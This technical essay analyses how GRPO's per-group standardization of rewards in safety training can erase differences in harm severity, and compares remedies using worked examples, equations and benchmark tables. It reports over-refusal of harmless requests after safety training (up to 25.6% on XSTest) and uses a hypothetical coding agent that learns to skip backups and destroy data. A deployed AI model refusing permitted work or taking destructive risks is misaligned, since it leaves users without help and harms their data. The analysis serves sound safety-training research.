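*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applied safety training to Mistral and Qwen models on 2,000 examples, using advantages that were centred but not divided by the standard deviation. The Qwen models began with higher rewards and less spread, which made their updates smaller, so they needed three passes through the data, compared with two for the Mistral models. Dividing by the standard deviation would have enlarged those updates, but one more pass was enough here.

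The extra weight is useful only if the grader's scores are accurate, because dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found this with a learned reward model. At a harm rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain only safe responses, whose scores are likely to be close together. If the grader scores safety on a continuous scale, the differences in most groups could therefore be little more than magnified noise. A yes-or-no grader that seldom makes mistakes avoids this problem.

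### Does training need to know how severe a harm is?

Suppose a model causes harm equally often on two prompts. One in 1,000 responses to the first contains a rude remark, which has a reward of −1. One in 1,000 responses to the second recommends a lethal dose of a drug, which has a reward of −10,000. All other responses have a reward of 0. A group with one rude remark has the same standardized advantages as a group of the same size with one lethal recommendation, so training penalizes the two harmful responses equally.

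One argument that standardization hides severe harms is based on the harm that remains after training. If both rates fall to one in 10,000, the expected loss per response is 0.0001 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. A parameter change that prevents two rude remarks for every lethal dose it adds would also count as an improvement. Training can even make a harmful behaviour more common if the behaviour usually has a small benefit, as in the example of the coding agent that skips backups.

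A severe harm also gets no extra correction when it does appear. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses appears about 100 times in a million. If a single response giving a lethal dose justified a large change in the model, a developer would want the first few such responses to have a much bigger effect than the first few rude remarks, but standardization gives both the same effect.

The opposing argument starts from the developer wanting neither harm. If the reward measures only harm, harmful responses get negative advantages in any group that also contains harmless ones. Training therefore pushes both rates towards zero, and the best policy for each prompt never produces either harm. Nobody has to decide how many rude remarks are as bad as one death to reach that policy, so a mistake in that comparison can't distort the training.

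A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose each prompt has its own parameter, the log-odds of a harmful response, and $\eta$ is the step size. When the harm rate $q$ is small, about $8q$ of all groups of eight contain a harmful response, nearly always just one. Under standardization, each of these groups lowers the log-odds by $\eta\sqrt 7/8$. The average reduction per step is therefore $\eta\sqrt 7\,q$. A small change in the log-odds changes $q$ by about $q$ times as much, so

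$$\Delta q \approx -\eta\sqrt 7\,q^2 \quad \text{(standardization)}, \qquad \Delta q \approx -\eta\,\tfrac{7}{8}\,L\,q^2 \quad \text{(centring)}$$

With centring, the rate of lethal doses falls 10,000 times as fast as the rate of rude remarks when both are equally common. But a single group with a lethal dose moves the log-odds by about $1{,}094\,\eta$, which is 3,300 times the standardized step. Steps that large can make training unstable. If the developer reduces the step size until this step matches the standardized one, keeping severity in the reward then has no advantage, because lethal doses decline exactly as fast as they do under standardization and rude remarks decline 10,000 times more slowly.

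The calculation assumes that the model can fix each harm separately and that the largest single step limits training. Severity matters when reducing one harm makes another more common or makes the model less useful. Such trade-offs can arise unintentionally because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A KL penalty adds another trade-off because it penalizes every departure from the starting model.

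The goal of zero harm also has a practical limit, because training can correct little once a harm is too rare to sample. A run of a million responses can't do much about a harm that has fallen to one in a million, and standardization doesn't push responses that give a lethal dose any further below that rate than rude remarks. A developer who sees no trade-off between the two harms still has a reason to sample more responses to the drug prompts. Choosing to do so requires some idea of severity, but severity doesn't have to be part of the reward.

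### What safety training has shown

*Rethinking GRPO* provides the most direct evidence on whether standardized training can reduce harm. The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, using eight responses per prompt and ordinary GRPO advantages. The table shows results before and after training. For HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which are sets of harmful requests, it gives the share of responses that were harmful. For XSTest, it gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

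| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 8.3% → 32.0% | 43.0% → 34.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 4.5% → 2.2% | 38.4% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 63.6% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 54.0% → 7.7% | 49.7% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

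Harmful responses became less common in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though three of the four models still responded harmfully to more than a quarter of HarmBench requests. The model with the largest reductions in harm also had the largest increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.4% to 25.6%. A developer might accept that loss of usefulness to prevent deaths but not to prevent rude remarks, so whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how severe the prevented harms are.

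The main obstacle in this study was that harms were too common on some prompts. The paper reports that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe and so had advantages of zero. If every prompt were equally likely to produce an unsafe response, about 92% of responses would have to be unsafe for half the groups to be entirely unsafe. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would not help with these groups.

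The researchers' method, Beacon, keeps the per-prompt divisor. It trains the model to reproduce a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, so the model has a safe target even when every sampled response is unsafe. Beacon also concentrates on the responses whose advantages differ most, and gives harmless requests their own reward and KL penalty to discourage needless refusals. With Beacon, Qwen3-8B responded harmfully to 4.0% of HarmBench requests, 0.3% of StrongREJECT requests and 2.0% of WildJailbreak requests, and refused 1.2% of harmless requests.

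When the method only selected high-contrast responses, 24% of responses to harmful prompts during training were safe. Adding the reference responses raised that share to 50%. Adding the KL penalty and separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests, without the reference responses, raised it just as much. When the reference responses were added to this second version, the share barely changed, but the average error across the four benchmarks fell from 4.7% to 1.9%. GDPO, which standardizes each part of the reward separately, had an average error of 16.1%, slightly worse than ordinary GRPO's 15.5%.

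Beacon's results are good evidence that the per-prompt divisor doesn't prevent training from greatly reducing a common harm that the grader can recognize. They are much weaker evidence about rare harms. After training with Beacon, Qwen3-4B answered each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests once and gave no harmful responses. A model with a harm rate of 0.3% would also give none 39% of the time. The benchmarks also report how many responses were harmful, so a model that replaced many mild harms with a few catastrophic ones would appear safer.

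A direct test of severity would use the same initial frequency of harm in each run and vary only the size of the penalty. *Rethinking GRPO* doesn't do this. *TAP* comes closer, because it examines the effect of raising the penalty for rare violations by an agent trained with GRPO. Where a larger penalty reduced violations, the agent still didn't check more often before acting. Training on groups without a violation, which the penalty can't affect, continued to discourage checking.

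The experiment would be more informative if harmless responses differed in usefulness, because a larger penalty would then change the advantages. If all harmless responses have the same reward, the size of the penalty cancels, so runs with penalties of 1 and 1,000 and the same random seed would produce practically the same model. Researchers could measure the rate of harm and the loss of usefulness at each penalty, then repeat the runs with centring alone to see how much of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

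## How can severity be put back, and at what cost?

The most direct way to restore severity is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. A developer can also share one divisor among more responses, or keep per-prompt standardization and multiply the result by a weight. Other options are to sample dangerous prompts more often or to set a maximum rate for each harm. These remedies restore different comparisons, and the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, can remove some of what they restore.

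### Removing the divisor

Centring alone preserves both stakes and severity. For the coding agent that saves time by skipping a backup but sometimes destroys the data, centring gave an average update of −1.97, which correctly favours making the backup. Standardization gave +0.44, which favours skipping it.

Centring makes the updates noisier because most of that −1.97 comes from the 3.9% of groups that contain a disaster. The update from a single group of eight has a standard deviation of about 11, so training has to average about 34 groups before the noise shrinks to the size of the mean update. Centring also removes the protection from faulty scores that standardization provides.

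*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* measured the effect of removing the division in two settings, both with eight responses per prompt. In the first, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with scores from a learned reward model. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths, with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Measure | With the division | Without it |
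| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate on creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Maths, one attempt | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Maths, at least one success in 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

The gain in variety was small, given that the untrained model gave 5.28 distinct answers. When the researchers also rewarded responses for differing in meaning from the rest of their group, removing the division produced a larger gain, from 3.35 to 5.49 distinct answers, but the creative-writing win rate fell from 69.7% to 68.8%.

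These results fit the earlier point that the division magnifies noise when responses are about equally good. They are good evidence that the size of reward differences can help identify which groups to trust. We can't infer from them how training responds to severe harms, because the reward model scored general quality.

### One divisor for the whole batch

Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation keeps the ratios between all the rewards in a batch. But the divisor differs from batch to batch, and a single disastrous response can inflate it.

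Take a batch of 32 groups of eight, or 256 responses, with rewards of 0 and 1 except for one reward of −1,000. After centring, the disaster is at about −875 and the other seven responses in its group are at about +125. Their squares add up to about 875,000, so the batch's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{875{,}000/256} \approx 58$. Without the disaster, it would be about 0.47. Every ordinary group in that batch therefore loses more than 99% of its influence, and the disaster's advantage is about −15. Raising the loss to a million would leave it there. If $N$ is the number of responses in the batch, the limit for a lone disaster is

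$$\sqrt{\frac{N(G-1)}{G}}$$

which is 15 for this batch and 30 for a batch of 1,024 responses.

This can reverse an update. Suppose all 32 groups come from the backup example. About 28% of batches contain no disaster, and they push the agent towards boldness with an average update of +0.47. The others push it towards caution, but their large divisors shrink the average update to about −0.03. The overall average is about +0.1, so training still makes the agent bolder. A batch-wide divisor restores comparisons within a batch, but when a harm appears in only some batches, preserving its severity requires a divisor that stays nearly constant between batches.

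*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, published in October 2026, has the newest comparison of the two divisors. It trained models to recommend films, books or music, with a reward of 1 for each title that a person had suggested and 0 otherwise. It measured recall, the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's list of 20. With the standard reward, which uses one person's suggestions at a time, the per-group divisor gave higher recall in six of ten settings. Across the ten, its recall ranged from 0.35 points lower to 1.21 points higher than the other divisor's.

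On a 2-billion-parameter model, the paper's own reward, which pools everybody's suggestions, gave a recall of 22.5% with the per-group divisor and 21.8% with the batch-wide one. There was no clear difference on larger models. The per-group divisor did little harm and sometimes helped, but every correct title in this test was worth the same.

### A fixed factor

Multiplying centred rewards by a constant avoids a divisor that changes with the data. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use

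$$A_i = 6\,(r_i - \mu)$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. They chose the factor to keep advantages about as large as standardized ones. For a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the best response gets +3, and for one with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, it gets +0.3. Standardization gives the best response +1.22 in both groups.

Weng and colleagues compared the two rules in a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training went similarly at first, but then the reward rose faster and peaked higher with the fixed factor, both on training prompts and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. This was a single comparison, with a different grader from the one in their main experiments.

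Scaling by a fixed factor preserves the same information as centring, but the reward has to contain that information. Weng and colleagues combine a rubric score, an overall quality score and automatic checks into one number between 0 and 1. For each prompt, they divide the rubric's weighted total by the sum of its weights, so a perfect rubric score is 1 whether the prompt asks for a poem or medical advice. This division removes differences in stakes between prompts before training begins.

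### A weight after the division

A developer who wants to keep per-prompt standardization can multiply each prompt's advantages by a weight that reflects the prompt's stakes. The multiplication has to come after the division by the standard deviation. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive this for a weight based on difficulty.

They want models to solve a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If the success rate on a single attempt is $p$, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises with $p$ at the rate $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. They prove that ordinary training with a KL penalty has the same best policy as this goal if a correct answer to prompt $x$ earns

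$$a(x) = k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}$$

instead of 1, where $p^*(x)$ is the success rate of that best policy. With $k = 4$, a correct answer earns 2.9 on a prompt where $p^*$ is 10% and 0.004 where it is 90%, a ratio of 729 to 1.

GRPO erases this ratio, because every response in the group has the same multiplier:

$$\frac{a r_i - a\mu}{a\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the multiplication comes after the division, $a$ doesn't cancel. GRPO also clips the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, but multiplying the advantage by a positive number still multiplies the clipped objective by the same number.

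Matrenok and colleagues call the weighted version of GRPO an empirical extension of their theory, because standardized updates don't follow the gradient of the average reward. Their GRPO experiments used fractional scores for computer programs and a nonlinear transformation of those scores. Standardization cancels only affine changes, so it doesn't cancel this transformation. The experiments don't test the weight for 0/1 rewards.

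The same step repairs the example of nine trivia questions and one drug-dose question. Each trivia question pushed the shared confidence parameter up by 0.5, the dose question pushed it down by 0.5, and the total was +4. With a weight of 1,000 on the dose question, the total is

$$9(0.5) - 1{,}000(0.5) = -495.5$$

and training makes the model less confident, as it should. Any weight above 9 gives the update the right sign, so the developer could underestimate the stakes by a factor of 100 and still push the model in the right direction. A weight of 5 would fail.

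A large weight also makes the update much longer. Dividing all ten weights by their average brings the total down to −4.9, but the trivia questions then have weights of about 0.01 and contribute almost nothing. A standard measure of how many equally weighted items a weighted set is worth is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

$$\frac{1{,}009^2}{1{,}000^2 + 9} \approx 1.02$$

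so the batch of ten prompts is about as noisy as a batch of one.

Because GRPO adds the KL penalty separately from the advantage, multiplying a prompt's advantages by 10 also makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward on that prompt. In the earlier two-answer example, this would cut the final probability of the worse answer from 0.04% to 0.0004%. One alternative from Matrenok and colleagues is to leave the advantages alone and change the strength of the penalty for each prompt. Weakening the penalty on a dangerous prompt would let the policy move further on that prompt, but it wouldn't help the prompt outweigh nine trivial ones that conflict with it.

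### Weighting responses

Weighting a prompt can't correct an update that points the wrong way. In the backup example, a weight of 1,000 would increase the average update from +0.44 to +440. The error arises within the prompt, where standardization makes the gap between a disaster and a safe response only about as large as the gap between a safe response and a success.

Correcting it requires a weight on the disastrous response itself. At $p = 1/2$, the average standardized advantages were +0.91 for a bold success, −0.88 for a safe response and −2.61 for a disaster. If $w$ multiplies only the disaster's advantage, the average update is

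$$\frac14\Big[0.99(0.91) - 0.01\,w(2.61) + 0.88\Big]$$

which turns negative when $w$ exceeds about 68. With $w = 1{,}000$, it is about −6. The weight isn't an exact substitute for the original penalty, since skipping the backup is worth the risk until the loss reaches 99. A developer who sets $w$ equal to the loss would make the agent slightly too cautious when losses are between 68 and 99.

Response weights are dangerous when a harmful response is the least bad in its group. In the group with rewards −100, −100, −100 and −99, the last response has an advantage of +1.73. A severity weight of 99 would raise this to +171 and strongly reinforce a catastrophic response.

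A separate harm score avoids the problem. If the score is 0 for harmless responses and −1 for harmful ones, a harmful response never has a positive standardized harm score, so the severity weight can only increase the penalty. The program can then subtract the group's mean again to make the advantages sum to zero, as long as it doesn't divide by the standard deviation again.

### Sampling instead of weighting

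A developer can get the same average effect as a prompt weight by sampling the prompt more often. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write this as an identity. If $d_0(x)$ is the original probability of drawing prompt $x$ and $w(x)$ is its weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\big[w(x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\big] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\big], \qquad d(x) = \frac{d_0(x)\,w(x)}{Z}$$

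where $p_\theta(x)$ is the success rate on the prompt and $Z$ is the average weight. Only the length of the update changes. The same holds if standardized updates replace the gradients. In the ten-prompt example, a weight of 1,000 corresponds to drawing the dose question 1,000 times out of 1,009.

Sun and colleagues define a prompt's best weight as the rate at which a chosen measure of overall utility rises with the success rate on that prompt. If success on prompt $x$ is worth $L(x)$ and utility adds up across prompts, the best weight is $L(x)$. Their method, like that of Matrenok and colleagues, bases the weights on success rates, which don't measure how serious a failure is. To weight prompts by stakes, the developer has to supply $L(x)$.

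Extra sampling can find harmful responses that a larger weight would miss. If 1% of responses to a prompt are harmful, drawing ten groups of eight instead of one raises the chance of seeing at least one harmful response from 7.7% to 55%. Multiplying a harmless group's advantages by ten adds no new responses. Extra sampling also replaces one very large update with many moderate ones.

Sampling a prompt more often takes more computation, since every extra draw requires new responses and leaves less time for other prompts. Like a prompt weight, it restores stakes but not severity. With more groups of eight from the backup prompt, the agent would learn sooner to skip backups.

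### Limits on harm rates

With a limit, the developer specifies how often a harm is acceptable instead of how bad it is. The constrained version of GRPO discussed earlier works this way. It raises a rule's multiplier when violations exceed the limit, so the multiplier is determined during training and the developer doesn't have to choose it.

This restores a form of absolute badness, because the program compares the harm rate with a fixed limit rather than with the other responses in a group. The limits encode how severe each harm is. If one harm is 10,000 times as bad as another, its limit has to be 1/10,000 as high for both to cause the same expected loss.

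Such limits quickly become too low to check. To be 95% confident that a rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 responses with no cases ($0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$). For one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million.

The table compares the remedies. Only a limit on harm rates uses an absolute standard.

| Remedy | Severity within a prompt | Stakes between prompts | Main cost or risk |
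| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centring only | yes | yes | noisy updates, and one faulty score can dominate a batch |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | within one batch | within one batch | one disaster shrinks every other advantage in its batch |
| Fixed factor | yes | yes | same as centring, and a new reward scale needs a new factor |
| Prompt weight after standardization | no | yes | a few prompts dominate, and wrong updates grow too |
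| Response weight after standardization | yes | yes, for harms | reinforces a severe harm that has a positive advantage |
| More frequent sampling | no | yes | more computation and less training on other prompts |
| Limit on harm rate | through the limits | through the limits | very low rates are too expensive to check |

### What the optimizer removes

Even if the advantages preserve severity, two common steps still affect how they change the parameters. *Gradient-norm clipping* scales down a batch's entire gradient by a single factor whenever its norm exceeds a threshold, often 1. This preserves the balance between prompts in the same batch but can change the balance between batches.

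With centring, the ten-prompt example has a total of −247.75. If all ten prompts are in one batch, clipping reduces the update to −1, which still points the right way. If each prompt is in a batch of its own, clipping leaves the nine trivia updates of +0.25 alone and cuts the dose update from −250 to −1. The total is then

$$9(0.25) - 1 = +1.25$$

and the model becomes more confident, as it did with per-prompt standardization.

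The other step is Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

Adam then moves the parameter by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt v$. (A tiny constant again prevents division by zero.) If every gradient becomes six times larger, so do $m$ and $\sqrt v$, and the step stays the same. Weng and colleagues' factor of 6 by itself therefore has little effect on Adam's step length. It matters mainly because it makes the reward six times stronger relative to their KL penalty.

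Adam also limits the immediate effect of a spike. If a parameter's earlier gradients were close to zero and one huge gradient $g$ arrives, then $m = (1-\beta_1)g$ and $v = (1-\beta_2)g^2$. The size of the step, in learning rates, is

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

This is about 3.2 with the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, and 0.71 with Weng and colleagues' values of 0.9 and 0.98. A steady small gradient moves a parameter by about one learning rate per step, so the first step after a disaster is at most about three times as long as an ordinary one, however severe the disaster.

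The spike continues to act through $m$. If all later gradients were zero, it would move the parameter by a total of about 32 learning rates with the defaults, or about 8 with the other values. The spike also stays in $v$, where it suppresses later learning. If $\beta_2$ is 0.98, a gradient 1,000 times its ordinary size adds 20,000 times the ordinary value to $v$, which makes the steps from ordinary gradients about 140 times shorter at first. This contribution takes about 490 steps to fall to the ordinary level. A disaster can therefore mask later updates, much as it masks other responses in its group. Clipping the gradient before Adam reduces this suppression but also removes more of the severity.

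Severity survives mainly as the relative weight of prompts within a batch. A developer who relies on this weighting should mix high-stakes prompts with ordinary ones in every batch. Sampling high-stakes prompts often naturally produces this mix and doesn't depend on any single large gradient.

### The same trade-off in Atari games

Researchers faced a similar choice before language models. When DeepMind trained its deep Q-network (DQN) to play dozens of Atari games from the screen, it clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Scores vary widely between games, and clipping let DeepMind use one learning rate for all of them. DeepMind acknowledged in its 2015 paper that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but after clipping both are worth 1.

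PopArt, a method DeepMind researchers published in 2016, made clipping unnecessary. It normalizes the returns the network is learning to predict, using a running estimate of their mean and spread. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The divisor changes slowly and applies to the whole game, so a ghost is still worth 20 pellets.

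A 2018 version for training one agent on many games kept separate statistics for each game, to stop high-scoring games from dominating. This preserved reward ratios within each game but removed differences in scale between games. That is reasonable for Atari, where a point in one game doesn't need to equal a point in another. The equivalent for language models would be one slowly changing divisor for each grader, which would preserve the difference between a typo and a lethal dose if the same grader scored both.

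### The case for keeping only the ranks

Every remedy so far relies on the size of a reward being meaningful. In *GOPO*, however, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) trust learned reward models to rank responses but not to measure the gaps between them. They use the rank-only rule described earlier, with advantages evenly spaced from +2 to −2.

They compared this rule with standardization on models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they measured win rates at eight points in training and three levels of randomness in the responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons at every point. On general chat, it won between 46% and 59%, and fell below half in five of the 24 combinations of training point and randomness level. In several experiments, it also reached standardization's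 best validation reward in about half as many training steps.

Some of this speed may come from larger advantages. Choi and colleagues show that the average squared advantage under GOPO is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

times that of standardization, or 1.71 times in groups of eight. The reward is therefore about 1.3 times as strong relative to the KL penalty, and the paper reports that GOPO moves away from the starting model faster. A comparison at equal distance from the starting model would separate the benefit of ranks from the benefit of a weaker penalty.

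The finding may be compatible with *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, where a learned reward worked better when training kept more information about its size, because the two changes affect different comparisons. Removing the division gives less weight to groups whose scores are close together. Ranking changes the spacing of responses within a group and gives every group without ties the same total weight. Both could improve on standardization, and a developer could combine them by ranking the responses and then multiplying by a weight for the group.

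For a penalty that a developer set in proportion to harm, ranking is the worst of the rules considered here. A response's advantage under GOPO equals

$$\frac{2\,(\text{wins} - \text{losses})}{G-1}$$

where wins and losses count the other responses in the group that it beats or loses to, if tied responses share the average of their ranks. Only the frequency of winning matters. In the backup example, a bold response beats a safe one unless it destroys the data, which happens with probability $q$. At $p = 1/2$, the average update towards boldness is therefore $(1-2q)/2$ for every group size, or +0.49 when $q$ is 1%. Standardization eventually gets the sign right in groups of more than about 560 responses. Ranking gets it wrong in groups of any size unless at least half of the bold responses end in disaster.

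GOPO can make the agent bolder even when a group contains a disaster. In a group with three bold successes, four safe responses and one bold response that destroys the data, standardization gives an update of −0.19, which favours caution. Under GOPO, the three successes have advantages of +2, +1.43 and +0.86 before averaging for ties, and the disaster has −2. These four advantages sum to +2.29, and dividing by the eight responses gives an update of +0.29 towards boldness.
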